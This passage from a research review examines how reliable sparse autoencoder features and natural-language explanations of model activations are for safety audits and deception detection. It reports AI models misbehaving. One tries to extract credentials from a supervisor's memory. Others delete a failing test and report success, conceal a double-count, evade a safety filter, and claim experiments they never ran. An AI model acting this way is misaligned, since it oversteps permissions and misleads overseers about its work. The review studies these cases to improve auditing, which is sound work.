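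In the simpler setting, where all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 with any learned feature.

In the more realistic setting, some features occurred in about one activation in 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

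The feature frequencies help explain how an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing so many of the true features. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. An SAE that finds only those features has much of what it needs for reconstruction, and it can approximate the rest with directions that correspond to no single true feature. If real models are similar, SAEs will mostly miss rare concepts, and many safety-relevant concepts are probably rare in ordinary text.

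TopK's advantage may not extend to real models. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Gemma activations and found that the frozen versions were again competitive. They attribute TopK's success on artificial data to the simplified setup.

The artificial data may also be harder than real activations in one respect. It has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs with 160 active features have one for every 14. On the other hand, its features occur independently, unlike real concepts. In a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered directions best and the other three designs did much worse.

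### An audit of the standard benchmarks

Artificial data can also show whether a test ranks SAEs correctly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. He repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores as SAEs trained, and checked three of the tests on artificial data, where the truth is known.

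Two of the tests did badly. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the features most associated with one profession and check that the classifier for that profession degrades more than the others. When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, both scores fell during training, as though the SAEs were getting worse.

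To compare the scores with the truth, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. The correlations in the table show whether SAEs with directions closer to the true ones got better scores. The noise column gives the standard deviation across repeats on a real SAE, as a percentage of the average score.

| Test | Noise | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one feature | 1.2% | 0.48 to 0.70 |
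| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 6.2% | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 features | at least 16% | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 features | 2.8% | 0.60 |
| Automatic label scores | 0.5% | not testable |
| Causal editing | 0.2% | not testable |

Some of the better correlations are misleading. Even with 10 features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation with 500 features had an even higher correlation, 0.71, on true features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. It should have had no correlation on those features. Chanin recommends against using either test.

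Probing performed best, especially a version that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. That version had noise of about 0.2% and separated SAEs of very different designs well. On the artificial data, ordinary probing tracked true quality, but probing with 16 features gave almost every SAE a score above 0.99 on single concepts, so it couldn't separate good dictionaries from better ones. Chanin estimates that two one-feature scores from the 5-dataset version must differ by 0.035 for a comparison based on a single run of each to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues found a lead of about that size, 0.03, for ordinary SAEs, although they averaged over three training runs.

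Automatic label scores can't be checked this way, because a labelling model needs passages to read and the artificial activations are random numbers with no text behind them. Causal editing can't be either, because it needs a real language model that can answer questions. The tests most directly relevant to labels therefore have no known truth to be compared with. The spelling tests for feature absorption come closest to having one, but they cover only one simple kind of concept.

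Scores for individual features can change a great deal with different passages, but the average label score for an SAE barely changes between repeats. Despite this stable average, label scores couldn't reliably distinguish four closely related Matryoshka SAEs that Chanin trained from three random starts each. Only 7 of 34 measures could, and four of those measured reconstruction.

### Training the same dictionary twice

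SAE training starts from random weights. If an SAE finds features that exist in the language model independently of the method, training from different random weights should produce the same features in a different order. To check this, researchers match features between runs by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (January 2025), Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both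 similarities were at least 0.7.

Two SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the older ReLU function and L1 penalty were more reproducible than TopK SAEs, so the design that recovered artificial features best isn't the most consistent on real activations. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope has the same random seed. Similarities between those SAEs may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

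Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better label scores on average, but some unmatched features also scored well. One, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. Its nearest partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about single characters inside words.

### Different directions in the same space

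An unmatched feature might be noise, or the two SAEs might have divided the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to find out. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated

p = number of other SAEs with a matching feature / 95

where a match is any decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75. Most features either reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. This criterion ignores the encoder, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% and 30% above.

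Features counted as stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and had less effect. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features' lower frequency.

Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at telling from the label alone whether a feature was stable.

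Although unstable features rarely reappeared one by one, together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every SAE. This part also had fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by stable features. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose one dictionary has the four directions

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

and another has

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

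Both sets span the same four-dimensional space, but no direction in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so no features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. Their SAEs recovered the right space but not the individual directions used to generate the data.

### Training data and crowded neighbourhoods

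The amount of training data affects reproducibility much more than it affects the usual scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of features in Gemma 2 2B SAEs that matched the reference under Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

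| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction and one-feature probing were already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, and label scores didn't rise consistently with more data. A researcher who looked only at those scores could stop training when hardly any features had settled. In two of three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs shared a random initialization, so the true instability may be greater than the table shows.

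Those examples also show why a loose match isn't enough to transfer a label. In one pair with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, the small-data SAE's feature was labeled as medical research and the reference feature as mathematical expressions and code. A pair above 0.8 had nearly identical labels about comparative adjectives. Ghosh and colleagues also found that picking unusually varied activations for training raised label scores in 79% of comparisons, although it tended to make reconstruction worse. A dictionary can therefore get better label scores without representing the model better.

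Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single training run. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k, the number of active features, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. About 64% of features were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3.4% at k = 256.

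Dead features explain part of the collapse, since 69% of the features at k = 256 were never active. Among those active often enough to assess, about 16% were stable. The setting is also extreme, because the activations have only 512 dimensions and the SAE uses half that many features at once. Still, the trend agrees with Paulo and Belrose's results and with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who also found fewer stable features and more unstable ones at larger k.

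The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear was neighbour crowding, the average similarity between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Crowding ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Combining six such statistics raised the figure to 87%. A predictor trained on the smallest Pythia model worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and, after rescaling, somewhat less well on GPT-2.

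Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer an SAE more possible directions. A crowded feature could also pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true partner, so they checked whether matched features were active together. The median correlation between their activations was 0.90 at k = 64, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so most matches were genuine. However, all their SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably made the features easier to match. It is still unclear how crowding fits with the shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

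Some of the instability is avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that small changes to the design and training of TopK SAEs improve both stability and reconstruction.

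### Labels on features that do not reappear

A feature's label can still be true if the feature doesn't reappear after retraining. The Supreme Court feature responds to country names in case citations whether or not another SAE contains it. Someone who uses that SAE to find such citations can rely on the label to the extent that tests support it. The feature's absence from a second SAE also doesn't show that the language model doesn't represent such names, because the second SAE may spread the same information over several features.

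If a feature doesn't reappear when the SAE is retrained, that undermines the claim that its label names one of the model's basic units. It also makes the SAE an unreliable inventory of the model's features, since a search for a "deception" feature might fail in one SAE and succeed in another trained from a different random start. Because a retrained SAE may divide the same space differently, researchers can't copy labels across by index or loose similarity. They would have to match the features strictly and test the labels again.

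A feature can reappear in every retrained dictionary, or survive every rewording, and still have the wrong label. Matching directions also don't guarantee matching behaviour. In the toy model, for example, features lined up almost perfectly with a concept but were never active for it.

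## Labelled features in safety audits and deception tests

When auditors use a label to judge a model's conduct, a wrong label can lead them to clear a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes how the company used labelled SAE features to look for misconduct during the model's training. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The company gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

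### Screening a training run

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. It used a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The screening worked as follows:

1. For each concept on a prepared list, such as deception, unsafe behaviour or reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), an automated pipeline built contrasting pairs of examples and used them to find matching features. The researchers added other features that they had noticed in individual transcripts.
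2. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in the transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as when the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it.
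5. They filtered the remaining clusters for notable behaviour and read the most concerning ones themselves.

The researchers chose most of the concepts before looking for features, as one does with a linear probe. This is safer than searching a dashboard for the word "deception". But a feature that separates examples of deception from other text may still respond to deception as a topic, so the fourth step is necessary. That step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a deceptive transcript on which the feature didn't activate. The cutoff also flags about one ordinary transcript in 100 for every feature on the list, so most of the judgement is made in the later steps. Anthropic presents the results as case studies and gives no figures for false alarms or missed cases.

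In one flagged episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the training set-up left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The solution was valid, and the transcript alone looks like a sensible workaround. The label added the concern that if the model represented the workaround as wrong and training rewarded it anyway, the model might learn to ignore other restrictions.

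That worry depends on the label being accurate for this unusual case as well as for the passages that activate the feature most. A feature for apologetic or makeshift solutions could also have been active. Measuring the feature's activation on similar workarounds that nobody had restricted would help distinguish these possibilities.

In another episode, the label added less information. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score, but anyone could see from the search commands what it was looking for. The feature was useful mainly for finding this transcript among many others, and a label can be good enough for that even if it doesn't describe the model's motives correctly.

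### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Anthropic tested one label's effect on behaviour in more detail. A user had asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign the change, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials in places it should not have looked, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for unsafe or risky code was active intermittently throughout, and peaked when the model proposed using low-level tools to read that memory.

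When the researchers turned the feature up, the model searched for credentials less, although the label might suggest it would become more reckless. It often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but without refusals. The model worked on the task by ordinary means and didn't consider looking in the supervising program's memory. The refusals appeared well before the steering was strong enough to garble the output.

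Anthropic proposes that such features have a dual role. They represent the content of a forbidden action, which makes the action more likely to come to mind, and they also carry a negative connotation, which at high strength triggers refusal. Suppose the tendency to act is 4s − s², where s is the feature's strength. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects could combine:

| Strength s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
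|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to act | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If s is normally 2, moving it in either direction makes the action less likely. If s is normally 0.5, raising it moderately makes the action more likely, but raising it further makes the action less likely again. Anthropic saw the second pattern in some other settings.

As evidence for the negative connotation, Anthropic compared the feature's direction with emotion directions it had derived from stories about characters feeling each emotion. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a similarity of only 0.13. That is more than two random directions in a large space would usually have, but it accounts for less than 2% of the feature direction's squared length.

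A simpler explanation is that the feature represents a judgement that something is dangerous, with no separate emotional part. Anthropic's steering adds the direction at every token, so it would mark even the user's request and every harmless command as dangerous. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would then refuse. On this view, the feature also represented danger during the credential search, but its normal activity was too weak to stop the search. To compare the two explanations, researchers could remove the part of the direction that overlaps with the emotions and steer again. If the emotional connotation causes the refusals, the model should refuse less often.

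The effect of turning the feature down is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports no comparison with a random direction for this experiment, although it made one in its work on whether the model recognises tests. The researchers also chose this transcript because the model had searched for credentials, so many kinds of disturbance might have returned it to a more usual approach. Random disturbance is much less likely to explain refusals that specifically mention safety.

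Under either explanation, the label describes reasonably well when the feature is active but is unreliable for predicting its effect. An auditor who turned the feature up to provoke bad behaviour could see only refusals and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

Emotion labels were misleading in a similar way. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. Steering towards "frustration" or "paranoia" had the opposite effect. This evidence is stronger than the result from the single credential transcript because it covers many scenarios and matches the model's behaviour without steering, where the positive emotion directions were more active just before destructive actions than before comparable harmless steps.

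A feature's effect can also change as training continues. Anthropic found that this happened often during post-training, which made it hard to attribute changes in behaviour to particular features. It also found no clear relationship between a feature's effect and how much its activity had changed. A label that correctly described a feature's effect in one snapshot could therefore be wrong for the released model, even if the same inputs still activated the feature.

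### What silence means

Anthropic sometimes drew conclusions from inactive features. In one episode, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No concerning features had been active when it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the leak was an accident.

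In another episode, the model had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A separate method, which describes activations in sentences, referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature that represented grader awareness. This time, Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned one.

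Inactive features therefore counted as evidence of innocence in one case and of a gap in the dictionary in the other. Both conclusions may be right. In the database episode, features for cheating became active as soon as the answer appeared, so the dictionary did contain them. But a feature can still fail to activate in relevant cases, for example because of absorption. Without a measurement of a feature's sensitivity, an auditor can't tell how much evidence its inactivity provides.

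### Features labelled "deception" while models lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, examined deception features while models told lies that anyone could verify. They adapted a party game in which players belong to opposing factions and one player is a hidden leader. They gave each model an invented game history and the role of leader, and the other players then demanded to know its faction. The model would probably lose if it told the truth but could win by lying. An unenforced rule forbade lying, but all 38 models tested lied at least once.

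The researchers then looked at Gemma Scope features. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The lies were told in a party game, so a feature for misinformation in the news should probably be inactive. The inactivity of the "deception and manipulation" feature is stronger evidence against its label.

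They also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In this version of the game, the factions were snails and slugs. The team adjusted more than 100 features with labels related to deception, but the model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, even with the features turned down to their minimum. Turning up the feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" didn't prevent the lies either. By contrast, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, so the controls worked for at least one ordinary topic.

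Suppression may have failed largely because the features were already inactive, since setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already at zero. The study's results can't confirm this, because the inactive features were in Gemma and the steering was done in Llama. As with any steering experiment, a null result could also mean that other features do the same job.

DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few for meaningful error bars, and they lost some of the data when accounts and a platform closed. They also took the labels from public tools, so the results can't show whether a label was wrong, a feature was insensitive, or the model represents a bluff in a game differently from other lies. A better test would use features whose labels had passed separate checks, and compare honest and dishonest answers to the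 same questions.

In a second experiment, the team found features that did distinguish between kinds of behaviour. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade shares on inside information, and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, identified it but didn't make it, or did neither. They looked for the features whose average activation differed most between trades and refusals. In plots of the activations, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

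One of the paper's two SAEs had labels, although the paper presents this result as a success for unlabelled features. The labelled SAE's most useful features included "securities market regulation" and "financial trading transactions". The more important difference is that the researchers chose these features by measuring them rather than by searching their labels for a word.

The experiment also doesn't show that the features detect deception, because making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The researchers built the prompts from different combinations of phrases, so the clusters may partly reflect wording. Selecting the features with the largest differences from about 65,000 also picks up some that differ by chance. Even if no feature were related to the responses, about four would be expected to differ between the groups by more than four standard errors. Testing the chosen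 features on new prompts would show how much of the separation is real.

### Sentences instead of labels

A short label can't express much about motive. In another Mythos Preview episode, a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission to a script. The model then planned a version in which the user would add the permission when starting the script. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but sentences generated from the model's activations included the claim that "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, without indicating that the model considered this wrong.

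The sentences came from an activation verbalizer, a copy of the language model trained to turn the activation at a single token into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how it works. They pair the verbalizer V with a reconstructor R, another copy of the model, which tries to recover the activation from the text alone:

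t = V(h)

ĥ = R(t)

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the activation, t is the explanation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The whole system is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it reconstructs activations, but from a few paragraphs of text instead of feature strengths.

Training these copies from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write what a language model might be thinking at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries, which gave an explained variance of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded explanations leading to better reconstructions raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

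The loss does not require the explanations to be true. If the verbalizer wrote "a letter about dogs" for every recipe, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into a recipe's activation, the loss would be low and every explanation false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) shows that something close to this can happen. It describes training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after starting one of them on deliberately false summaries. That NLA reached an explained variance of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started normally, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong.

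The normal NLA was not much more truthful. Reinforcement learning reduced its share of correct claims from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason is that reconstruction depends most on the final paragraph of an explanation, which is usually about the last token. Even the false summaries tended to quote that token correctly, so the rest of an explanation can be mostly wrong without making the reconstruction much worse. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so these rates don't apply directly to larger systems.

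### How the makers check the readings

Anthropic's own NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, though it still often invented things that weren't in the text. According to the same outside analysis, 64% of its claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for finer details. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and giving little weight to individual details.

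These accuracy rates cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors are more interested in what the model intends or suspects. No record exists to check those claims against, so the researchers tested some of them indirectly.

One method tests whether editing an explanation changes the model's behaviour. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and an explanation suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another test, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation led to more odd answers than steering in a random direction. This is better evidence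 than the couplet test that the explanation captured a cause of the answer, because the edit didn't mention odd numbers. However, the effect was sensitive to small details, and the set-up didn't seem to work on the public version of the model.

The team also compared explanations with other evidence. For instance, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English, and its explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies in the original language. The explanations also generally agreed with SAE features, though these features are often too broad to confirm a specific claim.

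They studied evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, in the most detail. Since the model's real belief is unobservable, they changed things that ought to affect it:

- They compared tests with real use. Explanations indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
- They steered the model towards or away from representing a test, and the measured awareness rose or fell accordingly.
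- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This supports using NLAs to compare tests, but the percentages don't estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. A transcript counted as aware if any one of 50 sampled explanations indicated awareness, so a false reading in one explanation per 1,000 would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The measure can also be too low. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed. In the Mythos Preview audit, verbalizer readings of evaluation awareness correlated only weakly with a linear probe for it, and Anthropic chose its examples from transcripts that both methods had flagged.

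In an auditing game, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor had to find the common motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

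This is an advantage over labelled features, though most audits still failed. It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The researchers had built the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned about the biases during training, so the verbalizer could have supplied some of the explanation from memory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer may infer things that an activation doesn't contain. An SAE's encoder has less scope for this because it performs only a simple calculation.

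### Current practice at Anthropic

In the months after the Mythos Preview audit, the internal analysis in Anthropic's system cards moved from labelled features to free-text readings, as the table shows.

| Model | Date | How transcripts were selected | How internal states were read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | SAE features, plus known incidents and tests | SAE features, emotion and personality directions, verbalizer |
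| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Monitors of outward behaviour | NLA |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Monitors of outward behaviour | NLA |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Automated behavioural audit | Interpretability tools, with scores from a judge model |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an AI investigator that reads a flagged transcript along with the NLA's explanations. It looks for explanations that contradict the model's stated reasoning or go beyond it. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the results. The process no longer uses features to choose which training transcripts to examine. Using NLAs for this would take too much computation, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. An episode with innocent-looking behaviour may therefore never reach the investigator, even if the model's internal state would have raised concern.

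In one example, Opus 5 was checking expense claims, and its visible reasoning identified that a receipt was about to be counted twice. The reasoning included a plan to keep both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the NLA produced "the grader likely won't care", although the task didn't mention a grader. The final report included the double-counted total and didn't mention the overlap. The NLA output suggests a motive that doesn't appear in the transcript, and the omission is at least consistent with that motive.

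Another example is more doubtful. A security policy stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database, and the model used a workaround without asking permission. The NLA's readings suggested that the model believed the user had already approved, but the transcript contains no approval. Anthropic interprets this as a false belief in the model. But NLAs often invent details about the text they are explaining, and the approval could be one of them. One could check this by editing the approval out of the explanation, steering the model with the difference, and seeing whether it then asks first.

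The readings can also sound more alarming than they should. When Opus 5 wrote notes for its own later sessions, the NLA readings repeatedly included the term "self-preservation". Anthropic wasn't concerned, because the phrases described the notes from the outside and expressed no wish to survive, but it considered the pattern worth monitoring.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes almost the same process. In one case, the model claimed that its new strategy for a computer game had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run the game. The NLA's readings included "never actually ran it in the session". This reading is more convincing than the one about user approval because the transcript confirms it. It is still uncertain whether the model represented the claim as false when it wrote it,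 or whether the verbalizer guessed.

Anthropic found no sign of significant misalignment in these patterns. However, the activations for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 came from early snapshots. The effects of features often changed during Mythos Preview's post-training, so these activations are only indirect evidence about the released models.

On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the latest version, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which is again a single model. Its system card gives scores as well as examples. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model rates each kind of internal state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the state to a specific choice by the model. For evaluation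 awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The scoring rule makes that omission more serious. A score of 6 implies that awareness influenced what the model did, which is a claim about the output side. But the judge reaches it by reading explanations, and a plausible explanation can link a state to a choice that the state didn't cause. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had tested the link directly by suppressing representations of being tested and comparing the results with random directions. Suppression moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly in the form of cooperating with users who wanted to cause harm. Repeating that experiment on Mythos 5.2 would show how much of the 43% reflects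 a real influence on behaviour.

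## Tested labels, untested labels and direct probes compared

A researcher who wants to find lies in a model's transcripts could search a dashboard of SAE features for "deception" and use whatever comes up. They could also test those features first, or ignore the SAE and train a linear probe on examples of lies. Searching for a label takes minutes and needs no examples. Testing and probing both need examples of the concept, so a tested label should be compared with a probe trained on the same data.

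### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets. Each dataset contains texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page. The researchers recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. Ordinary probes used these activations directly, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two answers.

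They expected SAE features to help most when data were poor, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn noise. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half of the training answers. In most of these tests, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods for each dataset, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results.

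SAE probes didn't improve results on average in any of these conditions. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall. In a direct comparison, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE features on a single dataset, using each feature's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time. But the ordinary probes had used only the last token. When they could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

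The study also found problems with individual labels. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" recognised English sentences containing that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and the feature was inactive on the French phrase. Another feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

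Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison in 2025 on a concept closer to safety, whether a user intends harm. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts. Some were harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

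An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE features couldn't fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

To find out why, the team trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes had an AUROC 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for new prompts. The SAE had discarded some information that mattered for the new prompts, and better labels can't restore it. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, though it still considers SAEs useful for exploration.

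In both studies, the researchers chose features by measuring them on examples. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) instead chose features by their labels, which is closer to everyday use. Their dataset pairs truthful answers with answers that contradict information given to the model. They trained one lie detector on 1,598 SAE features whose public labels contained a word from a list related to deception, and another on the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B. With 3,250 labelled examples, the AUROC was 0.903 for the SAE features and 0.993 for the raw activations. The raw activations were also much better with only 300 examples, where preselected features might have been expected to help most.

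The word list was loose and included "evidence", "trust", "juggle" and "twist". It also included stems such as "perjur", so the search presumably matched parts of words. If so, "fib" could have brought in labels about fibre. But the classifier could learn to ignore irrelevant features, and the SAE may have lost information, as it did in the harmful-intent study. A classifier trained on 1,598 random features from the same SAE would have shown how much the labels contributed.

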